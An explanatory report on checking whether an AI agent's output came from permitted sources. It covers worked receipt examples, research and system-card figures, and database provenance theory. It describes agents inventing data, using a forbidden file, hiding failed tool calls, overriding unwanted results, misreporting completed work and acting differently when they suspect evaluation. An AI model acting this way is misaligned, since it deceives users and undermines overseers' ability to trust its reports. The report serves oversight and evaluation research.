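# Checking how an agent's output was derived rather than what it contains

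## An output, the run behind it, and two ways to check

There are two broad ways to check an AI agent's work. An output check looks at the finished work, such as the numbers in a spreadsheet, the wording of a reply, or the state of a database afterwards. A derivation check looks at how the agent produced the work and whether it relied on the sources it should have. An output check usually takes less effort, and for many purposes it is enough. But an agent can produce a result that looks right, and sometimes is right, without using the material its user gave it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compared human and agent workers in data analysis, writing, design and other skills, found that agents often mask poor work by fabricating data. When should users reject a result that didn't use their material, and what would they have to look at to know?

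### Agents, tool calls and run records

In this report, an agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and calls tools such as file readers, databases and browsers. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly describes agents as partly autonomous systems that sense their surroundings, act on them, and use tools when a goal requires it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds in a glossary entry that they do this "with little to no human oversight", which makes checking a problem because nobody was watching while the agent worked.

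A language model by itself only produces text. To open a file, it writes a request that names a tool, such as a file reader, and supplies the tool's arguments, such as the file's name. Other software runs the tool and returns the result to the model. A request together with its result is a tool call. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, the result contains either the requested content or, if the tool failed, a description of the error and a flag marking it as one. The standard recommends passing these errors to the model so that it can correct the request and try again. An agent that fails to open a file will therefore often have a written description of the failure when it decides what to do next.

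The software that passes requests and results back and forth can also log them. The log of one run is the run record, which contains what the agent received, which tools it called, what they returned and what the agent then wrote. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a transcript, trace or trajectory, and separates it from the outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. A booking agent may close with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. An output check can examine the closing message or the database. Checking the database is plainly better, but it still examines only the end of the run.

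Some parts of a run record are more trustworthy than others. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on agent records, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish entries the surrounding software wrote, links a person or model inferred afterwards, and the agent's own declarations. They rank the declarations lowest, since a model can cite a passage it never used. A model's written-out reasoning calls for the same caution, because it is also text the model produced, not a direct observation of the computation behind the answer. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for grading agents without a second model as judge, therefore scores only externally observable traces and excludes private reasoning.

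An output check tests only the finished output or end state, for instance by comparing it with a known answer. A derivation check tests whether the agent obtained the output from legitimate inputs by permitted steps. It requires the run record and a statement of which inputs are legitimate, meaning which sources the task, its rules or its owner allow the output to be based on.

### Five receipts, three runs

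Suppose an employee has five paper receipts from a trip, for $18.40, $42.00, $9.75, $63.10 and $27.50. She scans them and asks an agent to enter the amounts in a spreadsheet. She also tells it not to use a particular file in the same folder. She made all five purchases on one card, and the card statement shows the correct total, $160.75.

In run A the agent opens all five scans, reads the amounts and enters them. In run B the file reader returns an error for each of the last two scans. The agent then opens the file it was told to leave alone and copies the right amounts from it. In run C the same two scans fail, and the agent invents $61.00 and $29.60.

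| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt 1 | $18.40 | $18.40 | $18.40 |
| Receipt 2 | $42.00 | $42.00 | $42.00 |
| Receipt 3 | $9.75 | $9.75 | $9.75 |
| Receipt 4 | $63.10 | $63.10 | $61.00 |
| Receipt 5 | $27.50 | $27.50 | $29.60 |
| Total | $160.75 | $160.75 | $160.75 |
| Total compared with the card statement | passes | passes | passes |
| Every entry compared with the paper receipts | passes | passes | fails |
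| Run record compared with the permitted sources | passes | fails | fails |

The employee's quickest check is to compare the total with the card statement, and all three spreadsheets pass it. In run C the fourth entry is $2.10 too low and the fifth is $2.10 too high, so the errors cancel. There are 9,059 ways to fill those two cells with positive whole-cent amounts that add up to $90.60, and all of them would pass, but only one is correct. The agent may have seen the card total and chosen the last figure to fit (bookkeepers call this a plug), or it may have been lucky, and the employee can't tell which from the total.

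*AutoDataBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write training tasks with automatic verifiers, includes a simple test that can show in advance that this check is weak. The test is for verifiers that do not really check the result. It is to list every assertion the verifier makes, cross out each one that a well-formed file of wrong values would satisfy, and see what is left. For the receipts, the assertions might be that the file opens, it has five rows, each row holds a positive amount, and the amounts sum to $160.75. Run C's spreadsheet is a well-formed file with wrong values, and it satisfies all four, so no assertions are left.

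A more careful employee takes out the paper receipts, which she can read even if the agent could not read the scans, and compares them with the spreadsheet line by line. This catches run C, but it cannot catch run B, because the spreadsheets from A and B are identical. Since *y*<sub>A</sub> = *y*<sub>B</sub>, any check *f* that depends only on the task *g* and the output *y* gives *f*(*g*, *y*<sub>A</sub>) = *f*(*g*, *y*<sub>B</sub>).

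A check that reads only the output can look as if it works when it doesn't. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk, had a scripted agent handle refund requests correctly, and then inserted one fault at a time into copies of those runs. One fault was a refund without the required eligibility check. The simulated payment tool paid out anyway, as a real one would, and the customer received the same reply, byte for byte. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged. A language model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of those faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often, including 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. The difference in flag rate between the faulty copies and the originals was zero for each of the four types.

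When Mohammadi gave the same model every step of the run and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 fault-free runs. Part of that result came from the instruction. When the model saw every step but was asked only to judge the reply, the difference in flag rates between faulty and fault-free runs fell from 1.00 to 0.69. A judge can therefore have the run record and fail to check it. The perfect score comes from single faults in one scripted environment, and there is little reason to expect it in messier runs. The zero difference doesn't depend on that environment, because it follows from the judge receiving identical inputs.

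For the receipts, the run records quickly show how the agent got its amounts. Run A's record contains five successful reads, and each amount in the spreadsheet appears in what the file reader returned. Run B's record contains three successful reads, two errors, and then a call that opens the forbidden file, followed by two entries that match its contents. In run C's record, the two errors come just before two amounts that no tool returned. The agent may have noted in all three spreadsheets that it took every amount from the receipts. That note would be a declaration, and the logged tool calls in B and C contradict it.

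Financial auditors have long made a similar distinction. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, describes recalculation as checking the mathematical accuracy of information and lists it as one of several procedures. When a company provides electronic information that it received from outside, the auditor should also understand its source and how the company processed it, and should either test whether the company modified it or test the controls over its handling. Comparing an agent's totals with the card statement checks even less than recalculation and inspection of documents would. Reading the agent's closing note is equivalent to inquiry of company personnel, which the standard does not accept as sufficient evidence by itself.

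In runs B and C, the agent could have been honest by entering the three amounts it could read, leaving two cells empty and reporting that the scans had failed. That spreadsheet would sum to $70.15, which would not match the card statement. An employee who checked only the total would therefore send it back, but would accept the invented figures.

### Four combinations

Whether an output is correct and whether its derivation is legitimate are separate properties, and all four combinations occur.

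| | Legitimate derivation | Illegitimate derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | Run A: the agent reads all five receipts | Run B: the agent copies the right amounts from the forbidden file |
| Incorrect output | The agent reads all five scans, but the file reader returns $21.50 for a smudged $27.50 | Run C: the agent invents two amounts |

People tend to forget the case of the smudged receipt. The agent used the right source and entered what the tool returned, so a simple derivation check finds nothing wrong. But comparing the $154.75 total with the card statement reveals the error in seconds. The output check takes less work and catches an error that the derivation check misses, which is a good reason not to treat one as a replacement for the other.

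Some developers of automatic checkers already score the two properties separately. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give each run of a web-browsing agent a process score, for how well the agent carried out each part of the task, and an outcome score, for whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that finds the right product and then meets a login wall can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome. The process score doesn't penalize obstacles beyond the agent's control, but it does penalize made-up information, which Rosset and colleagues class as an avoidable mistake. By this standard, an unreadable scan is an obstacle and $61.00 is an avoidable mistake. The process score is broader than a derivation check because it also covers effort and competence, so an agent that gives up after one failed attempt can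 lose marks even if it used nothing it should not have.

### Correct and correct-looking

In the example so far, the paper receipts exist and somebody can read them. In practice, a user often knows only that an output looks correct, and a wrong output can look correct to many people. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of when automated judges of agents go wrong, includes a retail case in which a simulated customer asks an agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a particular colour, size and style. The agent reports that both changes went through, the customer leaves satisfied, and a panel of human raters scores the conversation 5.5 out of 7, but one pending order was never changed. In another case, which received a human rating of 10 out of 10, a mathematics tutor works out that each of 11 players makes 30 passes, then congratulates the student on a total of 165, although the tutor's own working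 gives 330.

Someone could have found either error without a run record. The order database would have shown that the T-shirt was unchanged, and anyone who redid the multiplication could have found the tutor's mistake in the text. Run C's spreadsheet has no visible error. If the employee has thrown the receipts away, $61.00 and $29.60 are as plausible as $63.10 and $27.50, and the total matches the card.

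Runs B and C therefore raise different questions. In run B, everyone can agree that the amounts are correct. The question is whether the employee may still reject the spreadsheet because of where two of its numbers came from, and what she would gain by doing so. More evidence about the amounts will not help her, because she already has all of it. In run C, everyone agrees that a spreadsheet with wrong amounts is a bad one, but the employee has to find out that they are wrong without the receipts to compare them against. She can use the run record instead. It contains two failed reads and two amounts with no source, which is reason enough not to rely on those amounts. But the record cannot supply the right amounts or establish that these are wrong. If the agent had happened to invent the correct amounts, $63.10 and $27.50, the record would contain the same failed reads and missing sources.

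## Agents that invent or substitute data

In Run C, the agent made up two amounts for scans it could not read. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* reports a closely similar real case. An agent had to copy data from images of bills into an Excel file, which is trivial for a person. When it could not extract the data, it filled the file with plausible numbers and did not mention this, even in its written-out reasoning.

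### People and agents on the same tasks

The case comes from a comparison of human and agent work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. They chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, administration, writing and design. They hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each task and gave the same tasks to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. They recorded 48 human attempts and 64 agent attempts, and a program scored each one at several checkpoints.

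A recording tool logged the freelancers' every mouse and keyboard action and took a screenshot with each. Even after software merged consecutive key presses and scrolls, human recordings averaged 981 actions, compared with 34 for agents. To compare the two, the researchers converted both into workflows, which are sequences of steps, each with a goal stated in plain words. They split recordings wherever the screen changed sharply, and a language model merged related fragments and named each step's goal. A model then matched human steps to agent steps, and the researchers refined the matches by hand.

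By this measure, the agents worked much as the freelancers did. The two groups shared 83.0% of their steps and took the shared steps in the same order 99.8% of the time. But the paper reports that the agents' success rates were "32.5–49.5% lower" than the humans', without specifying whether this means percentage points or a relative reduction. If people succeeded 80% of the time, a 40% relative reduction would leave the agents at 48%, while a 40-point reduction would leave them at 40%. Either way, the gap includes arithmetic mistakes and trouble with file formats, so it doesn't measure how often the agents fabricated data.

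The overlap in steps is less reassuring than it looks, because agents rarely state their deviations and the labels on their steps often just restate the user's instruction. The researchers describe a step labelled "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed", in which the agent made up five entries and exported them to Excel. A reviewer who read only the labels would have approved it. The records were also incomplete for ChatGPT Agent and Manus, which account for half of the agent runs. The researchers could see only what these products displayed on screen and had to infer the actions from that.

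In another task, the user supplied 10-K reports, the annual reports that US public companies file with their regulator. The agent had difficulty extracting the numbers from the PDFs. It then searched the web for 10-K reports and worked from what it found. The researchers accept that, because these reports are public, the search may only have wasted time, though it could also have introduced inaccurate data. If the documents had been a company's private ones, the agent would have found no equivalent online. The researchers also interpret web searches like this one as mostly a way for agents to conceal that they can't read a file. The order of events fits that interpretation, but it is also consistent with the agent looking for a more readable copy, which a user might welcome if the agent said where it came from.

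The researchers suggest that training may reinforce inventing entries over reporting being stuck if it rewards any finished output. They observed only finished products and trained no models to test this hypothesis. When they gave an agent the workflow that a human had followed on the bills task, it viewed the bills one at a time, extracted the data and solved the task correctly. The agent could therefore have read the bills if it had tried a different method the first time. The same kind of help did not work for an agent that was struggling to navigate a file drive, probably because it already knew the steps but could not carry them out.

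### Cases from the field and the laboratory

The best-known case outside a study occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a programming platform. Lemkin said publicly that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. He said it also created a database of about 4,000 fictional people, although he had repeatedly told it not to make up data. The deletion attracted most of the attention, but the invented data was potentially harder to notice, because an application that would stop working without its database may keep running with a fictional one.

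In *Navan cofounder challenged his agentic AI to a 'deadly' game*, Hetzner (2025) reports an account from Ilan Twig, a co-founder of the business-travel company Navan, who built a virtual finance chief and asked it for five unconventional ways to cut travel costs. One proposal would have raised costs by $500,000. Twig introduced a reward of 10 tokens for a correct suggestion and a penalty of 15 for one that increased spending, but this did not help. After he warned of "deadly serious" consequences, the agent presented a saving of $500,000. Twig was about to implement the proposal when he looked again and saw that the agent had used the same method and multiplied the formula by minus one.

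The story, one person's recollection at a conference, doesn't establish Twig's conclusion that language models understand what a lie is and when to use one. A system pushed to return a positive number can change the sign to produce one, and nothing in Twig's account distinguishes this from an intention to deceive. The proposal deserved rejection either way, because no calculation supported the saving.

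Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes a screenshot that the investor Matt Smith posted after receiving 72 eggs. Smith had given an agent a photo of a shopping list, and the agent had put four cartons of 18 eggs in the cart. When Smith asked why, the agent replied that it could find no note explaining the number, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. Smith pointed out that the list had no such line, and the agent agreed that it had added the eggs without any reason. An agent's later explanation of a result can be as unfounded as the result itself, so it needs checking too.

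Laboratory work supplies a more systematic list. DREAMS is an agent that runs computer simulations of materials, and University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes five ways in which an early version repeatedly failed:

- It reported a final result that came from nowhere.
- It invented a value for a later step to use as an input.
- It worked out a number itself when a tool should have computed it.
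- It reported yes when the tool had returned no.
- It reused an earlier result that had stopped being valid.

The university gives no frequencies, so the list shows what can go wrong but not how often. The invented input is the hardest item to check. The later simulation really runs, so a check that only looks for the final number in the tool's output will find it there, even though the number depends on an invented value.

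### What happened to the source

The cases differ in what happened to the source the output should have been based on. In some cases the source was unreadable or missing, and in others the agent replaced it with a different source or overrode the data it provided.

| Case | What happened to the source | Output check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | Unreadable by the agent's method | Comparing the entries with the bills |
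| 10-K reports | Replaced by reports from the web | Comparing the figures with the user's files, if the two differ |
| Replit's invented people | Absent | Looking up a few of the people |
| Eggs | Absent | Comparing the cart with the list |
| Navan's saving | Overridden | Trying the proposal on past trips |
| DREAMS, invented result or input | Absent | Comparing with a known value, if there is one |
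| DREAMS, outdated result | Replaced by an earlier value | Comparing with a known value, if there is one |
| DREAMS, yes for no | Overridden | Comparing with a known value, if there is one |

The number that DREAMS worked out itself fits none of the four. Its source may have been good, but the step from source to result was faulty. An output check catches such a fault only when the arithmetic is wrong.

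An output check would clearly have been enough for the eggs. The agent's message referred to "the cart you checked out", so Smith apparently had a chance to compare the cart with the list before paying. An output check would have been enough for the bills too, but checking every entry against its bill means redoing most of the work. That is reasonable for five bills, but a user with five thousand would check only a sample, which can miss a few invented entries. The invented people are easier to detect, because any sample will reveal the problem if the whole database is fictional.

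The finished output for the Navan proposal was a saving of the kind requested, and reading it more carefully would not have revealed the problem. Twig caught it by remembering the earlier calculation and comparing the two methods, which is an informal check of how the output was derived. The proposed trial on past trips would also work, but it would be a small research project.

DREAMS is the hardest case for output checks. Researchers can compare a simulated property of a well-studied metal with published measurements, but a new material may have none, which is usually why they are simulating it.

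In the 10-K case, however, the agent may have found the same reports that the user had supplied. If so, every figure in its work could be right, and the output would be identical to one that came from the user's files. No check of the output could then detect the swap, whether or not it matters to the user, just as no such check could tell run B from run A.

### Rates in the 2026 system cards

These anecdotes do not show how common fabrication is, and the agents in the workplace study ran on models from 2025 or earlier. For more recent models, the best public figures are in system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and known problems. Their figures for such behaviour range from under 0.01% to 77.8%, in large part because the tests count quite different things.

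OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that resembles the failed scans in runs B and C. The model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the model's final message does not mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, the rate was 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 77.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can fail even if its answer is correct, because the test checks only whether the model tells the user that no search took place.

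The drop is large, but its size depends on the version of the test. OpenAI's original figures differed by a factor of 10. The later figures, from a slightly updated version of the evaluation, differ by a factor of about 49. The improvement also varied across the model family. GPT-5.6 Luna's failure rate was nearly three times that of GPT-6 Luna, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was nearly sixteen times that of GPT-6 Sol.

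A related test checks the closing message of a coding task for misleading statements, such as a false report that the model completed an action or verified its work. GPT-5.6 Sol made them four times as often as Astra. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke such statements and ran both tests without the instructions against deception that its products include. The results are therefore useful for comparing models but are weak evidence of how often deception occurs in everyday use.

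Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, came closer to measuring invented data. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. This suggests that the falsification depended partly on what the model had read about the consequences. But Apollo does not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about the model. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort, and a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

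The closest figure for how often agents invent results in ordinary work comes from a replay of 54,218 internal OpenAI coding tasks. A monitoring model flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.6% of the tasks for Astra and 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical examples. The flags also cover other behaviour, so the share of tasks with an invented result must be smaller, by an unknown amount.

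Some of OpenAI's other figures are hard to interpret. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticise the card for giving "barely any details" about an internal test of factual errors, not even the number of items.

The lowest rate comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic monitored the model's internal use and found answers that were misleading about the computation behind them in less than 0.01% of completions. In one of these, the model was answering a multiple-choice question about a company's net working capital. It calculated $5,700 − $2,400 = $3,300, which was not among the options, so it tried to guess the answer key and chose the option for about $3,600. Its explanation presented $3,600 as the result of the subtraction and left out the $2,400, because including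 it would have shown 3,300. As in Twig's case, but on a smaller scale, the model overrode an unwanted result and still presented the method as the source of its answer. If the answer key was $3,600, an output check would have marked the answer correct.

A rate below 0.01% is nearly negligible for single answers, but an agent produces many completions in one run. If a completion is one response from the model and a run contains 34 of them, as in the workplace study, such an answer could appear in up to 0.34% of runs. The rate also counts only cases that the monitor detected and that were at least as severe as the example.

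Other evidence from Anthropic suggests that milder cases are more frequent. Internal and external pilot users both mentioned fabricated data, often alongside confident claims that Opus 5 later retracted, although Anthropic did not find that alignment problems were a major theme in their feedback. Anthropic also had another of its models compare a draft of its assessment with internal records. According to that review, the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and then withdrew them, and Anthropic revised the draft in response.

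Anthropic also used language models to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes. The summaries showed that in some episodes the model fabricated execution output, file contents or citations for work it had not done. A clearer pattern was that the model gave confident answers without support. For example, the model's private reasoning about a cube-folding puzzle amounted to a guess that the answer to such puzzles is commonly B, but its reply to the user described an analysis of the diagonals on the faces that it had never carried out.

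The agent with the bills gave no sign in its reasoning that it recognized it was inventing something. To look beyond written reasoning, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activations into short descriptions. It applied the tool to transcripts that monitors had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of Opus 5, and repeatedly found that the model represented invented facts internally as fabrications.

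One of those transcripts involved an expense audit in which several policy rules applied to the same receipt. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The tool's description at that point was "maybe the grader is lenient". The final total counted the receipt twice, with no note. This is suggestive, but the descriptions are a model's output and can be wrong. Flagged transcripts are also not a fair sample, so they can't be used to estimate what share of fabrications a model registers as fabrications.

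According to the cards, recent models conceal a failed tool or falsify data much less often than their predecessors did on the same tests, but they still do it sometimes. None of the figures gives the share of ordinary tasks in which an agent reports an invented value.

### Loud and quiet tool faults

In runs B and C, the file reader returned an error, which alerted the agent to a problem. Tools can also fail without returning an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested how agents respond to each kind of failure, using 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading interface and a travel-booking service.

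Kraishan placed software between the agent and its tools to inject one fault at a chosen point in the run. Three of the faults were loud, meaning the agent received an explicit error because the tool timed out, had disappeared, or rejected a parameter name. The quiet fault returned a value of the right type and shape but with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing. The smudged receipt would count as a quiet fault, since the file reader returned an amount 22 percent too low.

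Six models completed 1,920 trials, including some with no fault. A separate language model judged whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem. Its input included the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but not whether there had been a fault. Kraishan also coded 92 of the trials by hand, and the model's judgments matched the hand coding on 85.9% of them.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
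|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents detected the three loud faults at almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%, although the faults required different responses. Detection depended on whether an error message appeared. In the last row, agents reported a problem after more than a quarter of sound results. Some of their reports after damaged results will therefore be coincidental, so the 58.8% in the middle row probably overstates how often they recognised the damage.

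Silent ingestion is when an agent accepts incomplete or damaged tool output as valid, without a retry or a warning. It differs from fabrication because the agent did get the value from its source. Its run record would look as clean as the one for the smudged receipt. In some of Kraishan's trials, the agent also smoothed over the conflict between the wrong value and what it had learned earlier, which makes the user less likely to notice the error.

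Using reasoning models did not help, and neither did telling agents to check their tool results. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which deliberate at length before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and were no better at finishing the task. The drop in noticing was clearest in the Qwen family, so it may not apply to reasoning models in general. Kraishan also told one pair of Claude models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was as expected. They detected 60.6% of quiet faults without this instruction and 59.6% with it.

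Checking the end state would not have made up for this. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a quiet fault the figure was 60.4%, which is within the normal variation. Kraishan's explanation is that a wrong value the agent only reads affects its report to the user but not the environment. A check of the database would therefore pass even though the user received a wrong number.

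Noticing a fault is also different from disclosing it. Kraishan measured what agents wrote directly after the tool's result, while OpenAI's search test measured what reached the user at the end. An agent could do well on the first test and badly on the second if it responded sensibly to an error mid-run but left it out of its final message.

The six models Kraishan tested are older than those in the system cards, and newer ones may handle quiet faults better. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 small data-analysis projects with planted flaws, such as missing values or code that turned broken measurements into zeros, and the model identified the problem every time. However, Anthropic describes those flaws as obvious, and a receipt that is $6 too low is harder to notice.

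## What databases record about where a value came from

An agent that misreads a smudged $27.50 receipt as $21.50 still took the amount from its source, while an agent that invents $29.60 did not. Telling such cases apart reliably requires an exact definition of "came from". Database researchers have worked on one for decades, because people copy and combine data between databases until nobody knows who first entered a value. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished the source data that influenced a result's existence from the places in the source that the result came from. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, put these and later definitions into one framework and explained them with a small travel database.

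### Two tables and a query

A relational database stores data in tables, with a row for each item and a column for each kind of information. The travel database has two tables. The labels t₁ to t₈ identify the rows and are not part of the data. The Agencies table lists two companies:

| | Name | Based in | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | BayTours | San Francisco | 415-1200 |
| t₂ | HarborCruz | Santa Cruz | 831-3000 |

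The ExternalTours table lists their tours:

| | Name | Destination | Type | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₃ | BayTours | San Francisco | cable car | $50 |
| t₄ | BayTours | Santa Cruz | bus | $100 |
| t₅ | BayTours | Santa Cruz | boat | $250 |
| t₆ | BayTours | Monterey | boat | $400 |
| t₇ | HarborCruz | Monterey | boat | $200 |
| t₈ | HarborCruz | Carmel | train | $90 |

A query is an exact instruction for computing a new table from existing ones. One query finds the agencies that offer boat tours and returns their names and phone numbers. The database can carry it out in three steps:

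1. Pair each row of Agencies with each row of ExternalTours that has the same name (a join).
2. Keep only the pairs in which the tour is by boat (a selection).
3. Keep only the name and phone number, and merge rows that are now identical (a projection).

The join produces six pairs, and the selection keeps the three that contain t₅, t₆ and t₇. Two of those belong to BayTours, so they merge in the last step. The result has two rows, BayTours with 415-1200 and HarborCruz with 831-3000.

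### Rows that support a result

The *lineage* of a result row is the set of input rows that contributed to it. For a single step, this is the largest set of input rows that contains no irrelevant rows and from which the step produces only that result row. For a longer query, one traces the row back one step at a time. The lineage of the HarborCruz row is {t₂, t₇}, the agency's own entry and its one boat tour, and that of the BayTours row is {t₁, t₅, t₆}.

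This set does not show that BayTours needs only one of its two boat tours to qualify. For that, Cheney and colleagues use the idea of a *witness*, which is any set of input rows sufficient for the result row to appear. If *Q* is the query, *I* the database and *t* the result row, the witnesses are

Wit(*Q*, *I*, *t*) = { *J* ⊆ *I* : *t* ∈ *Q*(*J*) }.

Both {t₁, t₅} and {t₁, t₆} are witnesses for BayTours. The entire database is also a witness, because adding irrelevant rows doesn't stop a set from being one. Any set that contains t₁ and at least one of t₅ and t₆ is a witness, so 96 of the 256 possible sets of rows are witnesses.

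*Why-provenance* replaces the 96 witnesses with a short list with one entry for each combination of rows from which the query derives the result. For BayTours, the list is {{t₁, t₅}, {t₁, t₆}}. Cheney and colleagues proved that every witness contains at least one entry from this list, so the list represents all of them. Their proof covers queries that join, select, project, rename columns or take the union of tables. These queries are monotone, which means that adding input rows never removes a result row.

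Why-provenance also shows which deletions would remove a result. BayTours would drop out of the answer only if someone deleted t₁ or both boat tours. Deleting t₅ alone doesn't change the answer, even though t₅ is in the lineage, so an input can contribute to a result without being necessary for it.

### The same result from different cells

The *where-provenance* of a value is the set of input cells, rather than whole rows, that the query copied it from. The phone number 831-3000, for example, comes from the phone cell of t₂.

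The name "HarborCruz" is less straightforward because it occurs in both t₂ and t₇. The query described above takes the name from the Agencies table, so the name's where-provenance is the name cell of t₂. Cheney and colleagues compare this query with one that differs only in taking the name from ExternalTours, which makes the where-provenance the name cell of t₇. Both queries return the same rows on every possible database, because the join only pairs rows whose names are equal.

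This proves that an output's content does not determine its origin, as with the identical spreadsheets from runs A and B. Even with both input tables, one still needs to know which version of the query ran.

The difference can affect which notes reach a query's result. DBNotes, a system for annotating databases, lets users attach notes to cells and carries each note along when a query copies the cell. If someone attached a note to the name in t₂ saying that the agency is about to rebrand, the note would reach the result of the version that reads Agencies but not the one that reads ExternalTours.

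Cheney and colleagues proved that if a query copied a value from some cell (the value's where-provenance), the row containing that cell is in the lineage. A row can also be in the lineage without supplying any of the output's text. For example, if the second version returned only names, none of the text would come from t₂, but HarborCruz would still drop out of the result if t₂ were removed.

Why-provenance also depends on how a query is written. For example, a table might have three rows, (1, 2), (1, 3) and (4, 2). One query returns every row. Another returns each row for which the table contains a row with the same first value. Every row meets that condition by matching itself, so the two queries always return the same rows. Under the first query, the why-provenance of (1, 2) has one entry, the row itself. Under the second, it also has an entry combining (1, 2) with (1, 3), because (1,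 3) has the same first value.

One way to remove this dependence is to keep only the minimal witnesses, meaning those that contain no smaller witness. Buneman and colleagues showed that these are the same for all equivalent queries. For cells, DBNotes has an optional setting that combines the where-provenance of every equivalent query, which would give "HarborCruz" both name cells as its origin. The drawback is that the recorded provenance then describes which data could have supplied the result, not which data a particular query used.

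### Derivations as polynomials

*How-provenance* records how input rows combine. Cheney and colleagues illustrate it with a query that lists every city where an agency offers tours, along with the agency's phone number. The query assumes that each agency offers tours in its home city. One result row is San Francisco with BayTours' number, 415-1200. The number comes from t₁. The city can come from t₁, as BayTours' home city, or from t₃, its cable car tour. The how-provenance of the row is

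t₁ · (t₁ + t₃) = t₁² + t₁t₃.

Multiplication means the query used the rows together, and addition means it had alternative ways to derive the result. The why-provenance of the same row, {{t₁}, {t₁, t₃}}, doesn't record that one derivation uses t₁ twice.

This notation comes from *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007). A commutative semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication. Order and grouping do not matter in either operation, and multiplication distributes over addition. Adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. A semiring need not have subtraction or division.

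Each input row receives a tag from the semiring, and an absent row has the tag 0. A join multiplies the tags of the rows it pairs. Unions and projections add the tags of the rows they merge, and a selection multiplies a tag by 1 or 0. Green and colleagues justified using a semiring by proving that a basic list of the rules database software uses to rearrange queries so they run faster holds exactly when the tags form a commutative semiring.

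Their main example uses a table with three rows of letters:

| Tag | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | a | b | c |
| r | d | b | e |
| s | f | g | e |

The query pairs rows, and may pair a row with itself. If the two rows have the same second letter, it returns the first letter of one and the third letter of the other. It does the same if they have the same third letter.

In the result row (d, e), the d can only come from r. The query can pair r with itself because the second letters match, pair r with itself because the third letters match, or pair r with s because both end in e. The three derivations add up to r² + r² + rs = 2r² + rs. In (f, e), the f can only come from s. The query can pair s with itself in two ways or pair it with r, which gives 2s² + rs.

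| Result row | Contributing rows | Polynomial | Support without r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, c) | {p} | 2p² | yes |
| (a, e) | {p, r} | pr | no |
| (d, c) | {p, r} | pr | no |
| (d, e) | {r, s} | 2r² + rs | no |
| (f, e) | {r, s} | 2s² + rs | yes |

The last column shows what happens when a user stops trusting r. Truth values form a semiring in which addition is "or" and multiplication is "and". If r is false and the other two tags are true, the polynomials for (d, e) and (f, e) become:

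- (d, e): (r and r) or (r and r) or (r and s) = false
- (f, e): (s and s) or (s and s) or (r and s) = true

Every derivation of (d, e) needs r, so that row has no support without r. The query can derive (f, e) from s alone, so that row keeps its support. Both rows have the same set of contributing rows, {r, s}, so the set doesn't show this difference.

This formal rule rejects outputs by their derivation, keeping a result row only if at least one complete derivation uses trusted rows alone. It does not test whether the row is true. The pair (d, e) may be correct, but the rule rejects it because it has no complete derivation from rows the user still trusts.

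Green and colleagues also proved that evaluating the polynomials after the query has run gives the same answer as running the query on data tagged with those values. A user can therefore compute the polynomials once and then withdraw trust from one source after another without running the query again. The polynomials have other uses, such as counting how many times each row appears in the result. If the table holds two copies of row p, five of r and one of s, then (d, e) appears 2·5² + 5·1 = 55 times and (f, e) appears 2·1² + 5·1 = 7 times.

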